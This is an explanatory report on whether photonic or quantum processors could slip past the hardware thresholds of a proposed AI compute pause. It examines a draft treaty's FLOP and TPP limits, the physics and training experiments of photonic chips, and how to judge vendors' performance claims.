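# Could photonic or quantum computing change the hardware that a compute pause would target?

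## What a compute pause controls, and how photonic and quantum computers differ from today's chips

A compute pause is a binding halt or cap on AI training above a set amount of computation. ("Compute" is shorthand for computing power.) Its supporters target computation because training the most capable AI models takes enormous calculations on specialised chips, which a government can find and count, unlike ideas. No pause is in force anywhere, but researchers have drafted detailed ones on the assumption that the chips are electronic, expensive, and needed in large numbers.

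Photonic and quantum computers might undermine that assumption. Photonic processors do part of their arithmetic with light, and quantum computers carry out a different kind of computation. Whether either one matters depends on what a pause controls.

### Training, inference and the need for thousands of chips

A modern AI model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. The developer feeds data through the model, measures the error in its predictions, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce that error (these directions of change are called gradients), makes the changes, and repeats. Inference is the use of the finished model, with its parameters fixed. One training run takes far more computation than one inference, but so many people use the models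 that inference takes up most of the world's AI computing, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Training and inference run on the same chips, so anyone enforcing a pause that stops training but lets AI services continue has to tell the two apart.

Compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, and nearly all the FLOP in a training run are multiplications and additions inside large matrix products. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter for each token (roughly, each word fragment) of training data, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP in total. A chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. Some writers abbreviate this rate as "FLOPS", so it is easy to confuse with the total.

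Nvidia's H100, the chip that most proposals use as a reference, can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for training OpenAI's GPT-4, and they assume that chips in a real run achieve about 30% of their rated speed. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 2,100 years to complete the training, while about 8,700 of them would finish in 90 days.

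The chips used for training would also have to work as one machine. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which each group of, say, 64 chips processes a different part of the data, and the groups exchange their gradients at every step so that all copies of the model stay the same. A training cluster therefore needs fast networking as well as many chips. Groups of chips that only run a finished model have very little to exchange.

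### The four things a pause acts on

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. In November 2025 its staff published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits AI development everywhere. The draft is useful even to readers who do not share the institute's view of the danger, because it gives specific numbers for almost everything it covers.

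The agreement would first limit the size of training runs. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to report it beforehand, open the code and data to review, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. The ban's threshold is deliberately below the state of the art. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they used computation as a proxy and describe their numbers as best guesses.

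Next comes the location of chips. Any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would count as a covered cluster, and within 120 days its owner's government would have to place it in a declared facility open to inspectors. To compare different chips, the draft uses total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers multiplied)

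A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, one multiplication and one addition, hence the factor of 2. The H100 performs 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second at 16 bits, which is 989 trillion operations. The advertised figure of 989 trillion already includes the factor of 2, so applying it again would double the result. Multiplying 989 by 16 bits gives a TPP of 15,824, the draft's figure for one H100-equivalent. The threshold for a covered cluster is 16 times that, a TPP of 253,184. A cluster is also covered if its chips hold more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, however slow the chips are.

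The two sets of limits are consistent. Scher and colleagues assume that a determined user would train with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the H100's speed, and would reach half of the chips' peak speed, so each chip would deliver about 989 trillion useful operations a second. The table applies the same assumptions to training runs of several sizes.

| Size of run | What it marks | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
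|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring begins in the draft | 7.3 days | 2 |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ceiling for further training of older models | 73 days | 13 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ceiling for new models | 2 years | 130 |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Estimate for GPT-4 | 40 years | 2,600 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Reporting line in the former US executive order of 2023 | 200 years | 13,000 |

The more cautious efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume raises the chip counts by a factor of 3.3. Either way, "thousands of chips" describes frontier models. A run at the draft's own ceiling needs only a few hundred, and 16 undeclared H100s could already exceed the ceiling for older models in under three months. The draft therefore has little margin for new hardware to use up. An undeclared machine as fast as 160 H100s would cut a 10^24 FLOP run from two years to 73 days.

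The drafters did not go lower than 16 because small clusters are hard to find. They think intelligence services can probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

The draft covers future chips by monitoring production. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and a plant they could not monitor would have to stop making them. This looks feasible because few companies are involved. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print them, and two or three firms dominate the fast memory that sits beside them. Scher guesses that about three factories in the world make all the processor dies, though he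 calls this speculative.

The last control covers how chips are used in a declared facility. Inspectors would have cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and the right to rerun part of a declared job to check that the results match. They could also require slow cables between groups of chips, which would severely hamper training but barely affect inference, for the reason Scher gives above. Chips whose use nobody could verify would have to stay switched off. The drafters acknowledge that checking use is the least mature of the four controls.

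Sastry and colleagues point to four properties that explain why these controls should work for computing when they would fail for algorithms or data. Large-scale computing is detectable. For example, a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon announced would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Computing is excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas a published algorithm can't be taken back. It is quantifiable, because chips can be counted and have a rated speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated.

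New hardware could undermine a pause without weakening all four properties. Much lower power consumption would make computers harder to detect but leave the other three properties unchanged. A processor from an unfamiliar factory would escape the monitoring of production even if the building that housed it were easy to detect. Quantification could also fail, because TPP includes a bit length, and a machine that represents numbers as amounts of light has no obvious bit length. Only excludability looks safe, since a photonic or quantum computer is still a physical object that can be locked away.

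*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that covers much of the same ground as the draft treaty through technical limits, traceability and regulation. Traceability means a global register of chips and identity checks on buyers, and regulation means export controls and production quotas. The technical limits rely more on the chip itself than the draft treaty does, for instance through a tamper-proof cap on the FLOP it will perform or a licence without which it stops working. Such controls work only on hardware whose manufacturer built them in, so a new class of processor would start without them.

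Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^20 FLOP per second as the kind of threshold regulators use to identify large clusters. That equals about 100,000 H100s and is about 6,300 times the threshold in the draft treaty. The amount of photonic or quantum capacity needed to undermine a pause would vary by the same factor, depending on which threshold the pause used.

Both groups accept that a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10^22, which 16 H100s could deliver in nine days. This is the main reason their draft also restricts research on algorithms and better AI chips. If new hardware needs ten years to become competitive, its effect on the thresholds has to be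 compared with the effect of ordinary software progress over those ten years.

### Where pauses stand in December 2026

So far, the only slowdowns have been ones that companies chose themselves. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In the essay announcing the delay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills in Congress on frontier AI, one still a discussion draft, that would each let a new regulator block dangerous models. The bill closest to a compute pause is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of Senator Bernie Sanders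 and Representative Greg Casar, which would halt advanced development until a new federal department had set up safeguards (Kyler, 2026, *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort*). None of these bills is law, and the accord that the heads of the large AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary (AP, 2026, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*). There is also no treaty, and Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for the one they proposed did not yet exist, so anyone drafting a pause still has time to get the hardware definitions right.

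### Photonic processors, optical links and quantum computers

People use the word "photonic" for three quite different things, and a regulator who confuses them will misjudge all three.

A photonic processor calculates with light. In a simple design, the brightness of a beam represents one number, and the beam passes through a component that lets through a set fraction of it, which represents a second number. The brightness that comes out is their product. If several beams fall on the same detector, the detector adds them up. Training an AI model consists largely of these multiplications and additions, which is why photonic processors attract interest. The method is a form of analog computing because it uses a continuous physical quantity, and noise limits how precisely the machine can read the answer. In *The physics of optical computing*, McMahon (2023) argues that the speed of light is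 not a reason to expect such a processor to be fast. He lists 11 features of optics that a designer could exploit and thinks that beating the best electronic processors will probably require using more than one of them at once and carefully avoiding several pitfalls.

An optical link carries data between electronic chips as light but does no computation. A cluster therefore has the same TPP with optical links as with copper cables, and every definition in the draft treaty still applies to it. The links can affect how far apart the chips can be placed and how well they work together.

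Quantum computers differ from today's chips more fundamentally than photonic ones do. *An Overview of Quantum Computing for Technology Managers* (2008) distinguishes "optical", which refers to the material in which a computation happens, from "quantum", which refers to a different notion of computation itself. The two are easy to confuse because some quantum computers are also made of optical parts and use single photons as their units of information. According to the literature study *Quantum Computing* (2016), the main obstacle to that approach is that computation requires photons to affect one another, which they hardly do. A product that a company calls a photonic computer could be either kind, depending on whether it multiplies ordinary numbers or manipulates qubits.

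A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit, but it can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Two numbers called amplitudes, a and b, describe this combination, with |a|² + |b|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², and destroys the combination. Describing 50 qubits together takes 2^50 amplitudes, about 10^15, but measuring them yields only 50 ordinary bits, not 10^15 answers. A quantum algorithm helps only if it can make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out, which researchers know how to do for only some problems. Qubits are also prone to errors. If one operation in a thousand went wrong, a computation of 10,000 operations would finish without an error about once in 22,000 attempts. Engineers therefore spread one unit of quantum information over several physical qubits and constantly check for errors. The protected unit is called a logical qubit,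 and a machine that corrects errors fast enough to run long computations reliably is called a fault-tolerant quantum computer. The number of physical qubits in a machine is a poor guide to how many logical qubits it can provide.

### The 2024 judgement

Writers on compute governance have mostly left photonic and quantum computers aside. Sastry and colleagues discussed them in footnote 128 of a February 2024 paper, after conceding that cheaper chips, better algorithms and training spread over many sites make computing somewhat harder to govern each year. They were not very worried that a different kind of hardware would make this worse. They called quantum computing "likely still distant and poorly suited for training AI models" and optical computing "mostly speculative". They argued that better hardware might make AI development more efficient, but developers would still need computing power.

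They cited a single 2020 forecast for the verdict on quantum computing and nothing for the one on optical computing. That is reasonable for a footnote, but it is thin support for a treaty, and it is almost three years old. "Distant" and "speculative" describe the state of engineering in early 2024, which can change. "Poorly suited" is a claim about what quantum computers can do in principle, so it should hold up better over time if it is true.

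Their last argument is probably right, but it gives a pause less protection than it seems to. A pause controls particular chips, made in a handful of factories and kept in buildings that inspectors can find, rather than computing power in general. Developers could still need as much computing as ever but get it from machines that the agreement does not count.

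## Judging whether a photonic processor could train a large model

A photonic processor could in principle do much of the arithmetic in a training run, since most of it is matrix multiplication. The difficulty is everything around that arithmetic. Numbers have to get into the light and out again with enough precision, and billions of weights have to change at every step. (Weights are the parameters that multiply a layer's inputs, and they make up nearly all of a large model.)

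### How light multiplies a vector by a matrix

A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of inputs, the vector x, by a table of weights, the matrix W. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. With inputs of 0.5 and 0.8 and weights of 0.4 and 0.25, the output is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

The inputs start as bits in electronic memory. A digital-to-analog converter turns each one into a voltage, which drives a modulator that controls how much of a laser beam gets through. An input of 0.5 lets half the light pass. The light then runs along waveguides, channels in the chip, to components that apply the weights by letting through 40% of one beam and 25% of the other. Both beams land on the same detector, whose current gives the sum, 0.4. An amplifier and an analog-to-digital converter turn the current back into bits.

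Designers can apply the weights in several ways, and their choice largely determines whether the chip is any use for training.

One way is to use a mesh of interferometers. Each interferometer splits light into two paths, delays it slightly on one of them with a phase shifter, and recombines the two waves. The delay sets how much light leaves by each exit. A mesh of N(N − 1)/2 interferometers can mix N beams in any way that conserves their total energy, so six beams need 15 interferometers and 64 beams need 2,016. Most weight matrices do not conserve energy, so a computer first has to factor the matrix into two such mixings with a row of attenuators between them, and then calculate every delay. This takes about 1.5 milliseconds for a 12 × 12 matrix, according to *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026).

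Another way is to use ring resonators, tiny loops of waveguide that each draw off light of one colour. Heat or voltage slightly shifts the colour that a ring draws off, which changes how much of the beam gets past. Each input travels on its own colour, and many colours share one waveguide. Because brightness cannot be negative, negative weights need a separate method. In the usual solution, described by Qin, Pong and colleagues (2026) in *Integrated photonic computing*, one detector measures the light that the ring draws off, another measures the light that passes, and the difference between the two currents can be positive or negative. If the inputs can be negative too, each multiplication in such a design becomes four.

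A modulator array sends the weights through fast modulators as well, so both the inputs and the weights can change every clock cycle. The multiplication can take place in the detectors, which respond to the square of a light wave's amplitude. *Photonics for AI* (Englund, 2025) shows that if the chip forms the sum and the difference of two waves with amplitudes x and w, one detector reads (x + w)²/2 and the other (x − w)²/2. Subtracting the readings leaves 2xw. The charge from successive pulses adds up, so a single reading can give a whole weighted sum.

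### Why larger arrays use less energy per multiplication

An N × N array performs N² multiplications for each vector that passes through it, but it converts only N inputs and N outputs. If converting one input and one output takes an energy c, the array spends cN on conversion, and each multiplication costs

cN / N² = c / N

Suppose c is 2 picojoules (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). Conversion then uses 0.031 picojoules per multiplication at N = 64 and 0.002 at N = 1,000. An H100 at its rated 700 watts uses about 1.4 picojoules per 16-bit multiply-accumulate, but that figure covers the whole chip and its memory, while the optical figures leave out the laser, the memory and the control circuits.

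This is the main reason to expect anything from photonic processors, but it depends on building large arrays, and every component absorbs or scatters a little light. In *Single chip photonic deep neural network with accelerated training* (2022), Bandyopadhyay, Sludds and colleagues measured a total loss of 10 decibels on a path through 91 layers of components, so a tenth of the light reached the end. Excluding the loss at the chip's edge, they lost about 0.08 decibels per component, which is very good. Yet a path through 1,000 such components would deliver fewer than one photon in 100 million, and a mesh for 1,000 inputs would need paths at least that long. Qin and colleagues list arrays of 64 × 64 and 128 × 128 among the field's recent milestones. The figure for N = 1,000 therefore depends on either much lower losses or a design with shorter paths.

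The formula also assumes that the weights are already in place. If setting one weight takes an energy r, and B vectors pass through the array before the weights change, the cost per multiplication becomes

c / N + r / B

If r is also 2 picojoules and N = 64, the energy needed is 2.03 picojoules if the weights change for every vector and 0.033 picojoules if they change after every 1,000 vectors, so an array that gets new weights for each vector saves almost no energy.

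### What training adds

The rule of thumb that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token counts three matrix products at two FLOP each. The forward product multiplies a layer's inputs by its weights, and is the only one of the three that inference uses. Training then works backwards from the error in the model's output, which is called backpropagation. The error product multiplies a layer's error by the transposed weight matrix (rows and columns swapped) to find the error of the layer before it. The gradient product multiplies the layer's error by the inputs it received to find how each weight should change.

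Some photonic hardware is well suited to the error product, because sending light backward through a mesh performs the transposed multiplication. It is less suited to the gradient product, because both factors are new at every step and neither is a stored weight. Attention, the part of a language model that compares each token with the others, also multiplies two new factors, in inference as well as training. Zhu and colleagues conclude that interferometer meshes cannot handle attention, because nobody can compute the mesh settings in advance.

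Modulator arrays can multiply two changing quantities, but this takes more energy than multiplying by fixed weights. In *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence*, Ning, Feng and colleagues (2026) project that a scaled-up version of their design would perform 9.52 trillion operations per joule with fixed weights and 4.60 trillion when both factors change. Their prototype used slow, heat-driven modulators and took in 12,500 values a second on each channel.

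Even the forward product requires constant rewriting, because no optical array can hold a large model. A 64 × 64 array holds 4,096 weights, so a model with 100 billion weights must be split into about 24 million tiles, each of which must be loaded on every pass. Zhu and colleagues report that the compact phase shifters in many meshes take between 10 nanoseconds and 10 microseconds to change. At 5 billion vectors a second, an array processes 1,000 vectors in 0.2 microseconds, so it would be idle 98% of the time with the slowest of these shifters and 5% with the fastest. With a million vectors per tile, it would be idle only 5% of the time even with the slowest. Training processes millions of tokens per step, which helps, but developers spread them over many chips to finish sooner, so each chip processes fewer. Frequent rewriting also wears out phase-change materials, which some designs use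 because they hold a weight without power. Zhu and colleagues say these materials may not last if used for training.

Between the matrix products, a network applies nonlinear functions, such as one that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Without them, many layers would be equivalent to one. Because photons hardly affect one another, most photonic processors leave this step to electronics. It takes only about N operations for every N² multiplications, but the processor has to convert each result from light to an electrical signal and back. Training also requires the slopes of these functions.

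Training also requires memory for more than the weights. Adam, a widely used method for updating weights, keeps two running averages for every weight. A typical arrangement takes 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight and eight for the averages. A model with 100 billion weights would therefore need 1.6 terabytes, none of which can be stored as light. That would exceed the draft treaty's memory threshold of 1,280 gigabytes for a covered cluster, if the definition counts memory attached to a photonic processor.

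That memory also has to supply data as fast as the arrays use it. A 64 × 64 array at 5 billion vectors a second performs about 20 trillion multiplications a second, so matching the multiply-accumulate rate of one H100 would take 24 arrays. With one byte per input, they would need 7.7 terabytes of inputs a second and would produce an equal number of outputs. An H100's main memory delivers about 3.35 terabytes a second, so most of the data would have to come from electronic buffers beside the arrays, much as it does in today's chips.

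### Precision and noise

Light arrives as photons, at random moments. If a detector receives n photons on average, the count varies by about √n from one reading to the next. This variation is called shot noise, and no improvement in the detector removes it from ordinary laser light. To tell apart 2^b levels, which is b bits of precision, the signal has to be about 2^b times as large as the noise:

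n / √n = √n ≈ 2^b, so n ≈ 4^b

Each extra bit therefore takes about four times as much light. An 8-bit reading needs some 65,000 photons, or 0.008 picojoules at the infrared wavelengths these chips use, which is negligible. A 16-bit reading needs 4.3 billion photons, or 550 picojoules. That comes to 8.6 picojoules for each of the 64 multiplications in one weighted sum, six times the total energy an H100 uses per multiplication. These figures cover only the light that reaches the detector, so the laser has to supply more to make up for losses on the way.

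In Zhu and colleagues' model, laser power doubles with each added bit of precision rather than quadruples. That is right when most of the noise comes from the detector's electronics and stays constant however bright the light is. Shot noise dominates at high brightness, so the factor of four matters most where precision is high.

In practice, as precision rises, the converters start to use a lot of energy before the light does. Zhu and colleagues assume that converter energy also doubles with each bit. If an 8-bit conversion uses 2 picojoules, a 16-bit one uses 512, or 8 picojoules per multiplication at N = 64. In their simulations, energy use climbs so steeply with precision that they call it a "precision wall".

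Inference can stay well below that limit. Neural networks can run at an effective precision of about 4 bits, according to *Accelerating Optical Communications with AI*, an undated *Communications of the ACM* article whose latest reference is from 2022. Training is harder because gradients vary enormously in size. Digital chips handle this with floating-point numbers, which store a few significant digits and a scale. One common 8-bit format covers values from about 0.002 to 448. An analog signal has no separate scale, so covering the same range in steps of 0.002 would take about 230,000 levels, or nearly 18 bits.

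Electronics can partly work around this by dividing each block of numbers by its largest value before conversion and multiplying the result by that value afterwards. Since developers already train with 8-bit floating-point numbers that have only about four significant bits, an optical array with 8 bits and good scaling might be precise enough for the matrix products. The weights would still need a more precise copy in digital memory. Without it, a change of 0.0001 in one training step would disappear if the optical component could move only in steps of 1/256, and thousands of such changes would never add up.

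### The energy of the whole machine

A photonic processor can save energy only on the work that moves to light. If f is the share of a machine's energy that this work used to take, and g is the factor by which light reduces it, then

remaining energy = (1 − f) + f / g

With f = 0.5 and g = 10, the machine still uses 0.5 + 0.05, or 55%, of the original energy. Raising g to 100 lowers this only to 50.5%.

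| Share moved to light (f) | Energy left at g = 10 | Energy left at g = 100 | Limit, however large g is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 70% | 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 28% | 21% | 20% |
| 95% | 14.5% | 6% | 5% |

g has to include the converters, modulators and laser, because counting only the optical core can give a value of 1,000 when the true one is closer to 3. The value of f depends on the machine and the model. The forward product accounts for a third of the arithmetic in training, so a chip that accelerates nothing else can't push f above about 33%, even if multiplication took all the energy, which it doesn't. Englund, whose slides are otherwise enthusiastic about optics, writes that data movement dominates today's AI chips, "not raw processing".

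The same formula applies to time if f is a share of the running time. The time version matters more for a pause because the draft treaty limits operations and computing capacity, not energy.

### Experiments in training on the chip

Most photonic networks get their weights from a digital computer. Those that learn on the optical hardware itself ("in situ") have been very small, but the experiments show which parts of training can be done optically and which the researchers left to electronics.

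In *Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in photonic neural networks* (*Science*, 2023), Pai, Sun and colleagues measured gradients with light. They sent the input forwards through a mesh, then the error backwards, then a combination of the two forwards, and recorded the optical power at each phase shifter on all three passes. The gradient for a shifter is half of what remains after subtracting the first two readings from the third. The method requires a power reading at every adjustable component, which the team took with an infrared camera on a motorised stage. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) also lists continuous monitoring throughout the network, at every step, as a requirement of the method.

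Measurement errors lowered the network's accuracy. On the harder of two tasks, it reached 94% on test data, and 98% when the researchers replaced its faulty phase measurements with calculated ones. Gradients also became less accurate as the network approached a solution. Pai and colleagues note that such errors lengthened training, which offset some of the speed gained on each step. For a 64-port version, they estimated a threefold energy saving on backpropagation, assuming well-integrated electronics.

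Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (*Nature Photonics*, 2024) avoided the backward pass. They shifted all 132 settings of their chip at once by small random amounts, measured how much the error rose or fell, and adjusted the settings accordingly. This forward-only training doesn't require sending light backwards or taking measurements inside the network. But each trial measures the slope in only one random direction. On average, a random direction among D settings captures 1/D of the gradient's squared length, so in the worst case the number of steps grows in proportion to D, which is manageable for 132 settings but would be impractical for 100 billion.

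In *Silicon Photonic Architecture for Training Deep Neural Networks with Direct Feedback Alignment*, Filipovich, Guo and colleagues (2021) proposed a chip that sends the output error straight to each layer instead of passing it back layer by layer. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits using multiplication results from real optical hardware.

The most complete demonstration so far is by Ashtiani, Idjadi and Kim (2025), in *Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training*, which *Nature* published in 2026. Their chip has separate circuits for the forward and backward passes, and it uses modulators to imitate both a nonlinear function and its slope, which earlier integrated systems had left to a computer. They emphasise that training on the chip makes the network robust to manufacturing differences between chips. When they trained the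 network on a computer and copied the weights to the chip, accuracy varied considerably over five trials. Training on the chip matched an ideal digital network each time, because it corrected for the chip's flaws.

| Experiment | Network | Task and best test accuracy | What stayed electronic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pai and colleagues | 3 layers, 4 ports; one mesh reused for each layer | Sorting points in a plane: 96% and 94% | Nonlinear functions, gradient subtraction, Adam updates |
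| Bandyopadhyay and colleagues | 3 layers, 132 settings | Recognising vowels: 92.7%, the same as a digital model | Digitised readout, error calculation, updates |
| Ashtiani and colleagues | 2 inputs, 8 hidden units, 1 output; 24 weights | Sorting points in a plane: 92.5%, where guessing gives 50% | Training data, final nonlinear function, error calculation, stored intermediate results |

By the six-FLOP rule, the point-sorting run of Ashtiani and colleagues (24 weights, 50 training points, 40 passes) took about 290,000 FLOP. Monitoring under the draft treaty begins at 10^22 FLOP. Nobody has shown how errors, heat and calibration behave with a million weights, let alone 100 billion. The small size of the run does not prove that larger networks are impossible, since the researchers wanted to test a method rather than build a fast machine. However, Ashtiani and colleagues write that a large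 photonic processor able to compete with today's AI chips "seems to be a distant goal".

Training each photonic chip to compensate for its own flaws may also cause problems in large runs, where many groups of chips have to hold identical copies of the model. Settings tuned to one chip's flaws would not produce the same results on another. Developers would have to calibrate every chip to a common standard or find a training method that tolerates the differences.

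Some groups combine digital training with a short optical phase. In *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training*, Ranjan, Thakral and Sehgal (2026) trained a digital replica of a 1,796-weight chip to 97.45% accuracy on handwritten digits. They then transferred the weights to a simulated chip with realistic flaws and ran 500 steps of forward-only adjustment, after which accuracy was 94.49%. The digital computer does nearly all the learning in this approach, and the optical phase recovers some of the accuracy lost in the transfer.

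Ning and colleagues went further and trained only on a computer, using a model of their chip that included its measured noise and flaws. They argue that training on the hardware requires extra monitoring circuits and feedback loops and takes a great deal of time. They had a working modulator array and chose not to train on it, which is some evidence that training on such hardware is not yet practical.

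### Conversion and memory: the dispute

Optimists and sceptics mostly agree about the physics. They disagree about how much of a real machine's cost the optics can remove.

Zhu and colleagues give the best evidence for the optimists, because they simulated complete systems with converters, lasers and memory. With eight 8 × 8 cores, 12 colours of light and 8-bit precision, a simulated modulator array designed for changing operands performed more operations per joule than Nvidia's B200, a newer chip than the H100. Larger cores and more colours improved efficiency further, consistent with the c/N formula, while faster clocks gave diminishing gains. They also review work that would help with training in particular. Lithium niobate modulators can change weights more than 40 billion times a second. Another design puts a small capacitor beside each ring to hold its voltage, so that N converters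 can serve N² weights.

Englund adds that optics can copy data with almost no overhead, since splitting a beam sends one input to many rows of a matrix without a new conversion. Qin and colleagues expect the largest gains from sending many colours and beam shapes through the same waveguide, which they say could be "a new paradigm". But they also list unsolved problems with conversion efficiency, parallelism, component size, reconfiguration and robustness.

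Sceptics start with the same simulations, in which meshes and ring arrays, the focus of much of the research, did far worse than the modulator array once Zhu and colleagues counted the whole system. Conversion and modulation remained the largest use of energy in every design they varied. *Metadevices that compute* (Hadia, Tsilipakos and colleagues, November 2026) still named optical loss, noise, limited precision and conversion overhead as obstacles to practical machines.

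An older objection comes from Luminous Computing, which set out to build a photonic AI processor but switched to an electronic one with optical links. Its president, Michael Hochberg, told Communications of the ACM that the bottlenecks "were elsewhere in the system". In the same article, Alexander Tait of Queen's University in Ontario estimated that 500 ring-based neurons on one square centimetre would draw a kilowatt at 10 gigahertz, mainly because each ring needs a heater. Tait considered the heaters "certainly a solvable problem". Designs have since changed, so his estimate is now of historical interest, and Hochberg's objection is the more relevant of the two.

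Conversion should become less of an obstacle as arrays grow, because the energy it takes per operation falls with N, but the memory problem does not shrink in the same way. The weights, gradients and running averages are still held in memory, and faster arithmetic requires them to be delivered sooner. Zhu and colleagues found that data movement used less energy than conversion, but they tested only single products of 2.1 million multiplications, all typical of inference. A training run that streams terabytes of weights and averages would probably use a larger share of its energy on memory. If so, f stays modest for training even when g becomes large. Photonic processors would then be more likely to reach large-scale training as parts of hybrid machines, in which electronics hold the model and compute the updates, than as replacements for electronic chips.

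### A checklist for a given chip

A regulator who has to classify a new photonic processor can work through six questions.

1. How fast can the weights change, and how many changes do the components survive? If the factory fixes the weights, or if they take milliseconds to set, the chip can only run models.
2. Can the chip multiply two quantities that both change at every step? If it can't, the gradient product and attention stay electronic, and the chip can at most assist training.
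3. Which hardware computes the error and gradient products? A chip that does only the forward product handles a third of the arithmetic.
4. How precise are the results at full speed, and does the machine rescale numbers block by block? Four bits may be enough for inference. For training, the better evidence is a network of at least several million weights that learned through the optical hardware and matched its digital equivalent.
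5. Where are the precise weights and the optimiser's averages? A processor without fast access to roughly 16 bytes per weight can't train a large model by itself, though it may do so when connected to electronic chips that have the memory.
6. How fast is the complete machine on an actual training step, with conversion, memory and updates included?

A chip that passes all six questions could train a large model. One that passes the first and does some of the matrix products at useful speed could assist, and the regulator should assess that hybrid machine as a whole, because the electronics beside the chip can supply what it lacks. Other chips only run models. In *Cross-platform frequency-domain physical neural networks with identical models and parameters*, Xi, Ji and colleagues (2026) used their optical network only to run a model. It sorted pictures of clothing into four classes with 97.6%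 accuracy, using weights from a digital computer. The modulator array of Ning and colleagues passes the second question and could assist training if a faster version performs as they project. Ashtiani and colleagues' chip does learn, but with 24 weights it fails the fourth question by a factor of at least 100,000.

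## Comparing photonic chips' claimed performance with today's AI chips

A photonic processor that could train a model would still matter little to a pause if it were slow, and all photonic processors so far have been slow. The fastest one to have run complete AI models in a peer-reviewed test performs about a fifteenth as many operations a second as an H100. But one company projects that a single planned processor will equal 119 H100s, more than seven times the draft treaty's limit for an undeclared set of chips. A regulator needs a consistent way to judge how seriously to take such claims.

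### How to read a performance claim

The conversion itself is short. It divides the chip's TPP by that of an H100:

H100-equivalents = (trillions of operations per second × bit length) / 15,824

Choosing the right rate and bit length is the hard part of the comparison. Q.ANT, a Stuttgart company that sells photonic processors as cards for ordinary servers, is a useful first case because it publishes many figures. When it launched its current card, the NPU Gen 2, Q.ANT (2025) advertised up to 30 times lower energy use and 50 times higher performance on complex workloads.

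The significance of a photonic chip's claimed speedup depends on whether anyone measured it on a finished machine and what they compared it with. Q.ANT's *Higher Performance, Less Energy* (2026) gives results from the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich, where the company's new card multiplied matrices more than 50 times as fast as its first-generation card and used a sixth of the energy on typical workloads. But the first-generation card was extremely slow. The new card performs 8 billion operations a second, according to its datasheet, Q.ANT's *The Photonic AI Accelerator* (2026), whereas an H100 performs 989 trillion.

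The comparison also needs to establish whether the claimed rate is peak or sustained. A peak rate is the number of multipliers times the clock speed, which assumes that no multiplier ever waits for data. A sustained rate is the number of useful results per second over a whole job, and it determines how long a training run takes. The draft treaty assumes that a determined user would reach half of the peak. That is reasonable for electronic chips, whose software has had years of tuning, but a new photonic chip could fall far short of it.

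The number format affects TPP as much as the speed does. Q.ANT's card accepts 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 0.128, about 1/124,000 of an H100's. That figure may be too high, because an analog machine's stated format can describe its inputs and outputs while the light between them carries fewer bits.

Energy figures depend on which parts the company counted. On its product page, Q.ANT compares 0.076 picojoules for an 8-bit operation in its optical material with 2.3 picojoules in conventional electronics, a 30-fold difference that matches the advertised saving. But the whole card draws 150 watts, or 18,750 picojoules per operation at 8 billion operations a second. This is about 250,000 times the optical figure and 26,000 times what an H100 uses per operation at its rated speed. A useful power figure has to include the laser, the converters, the control electronics and the memory.

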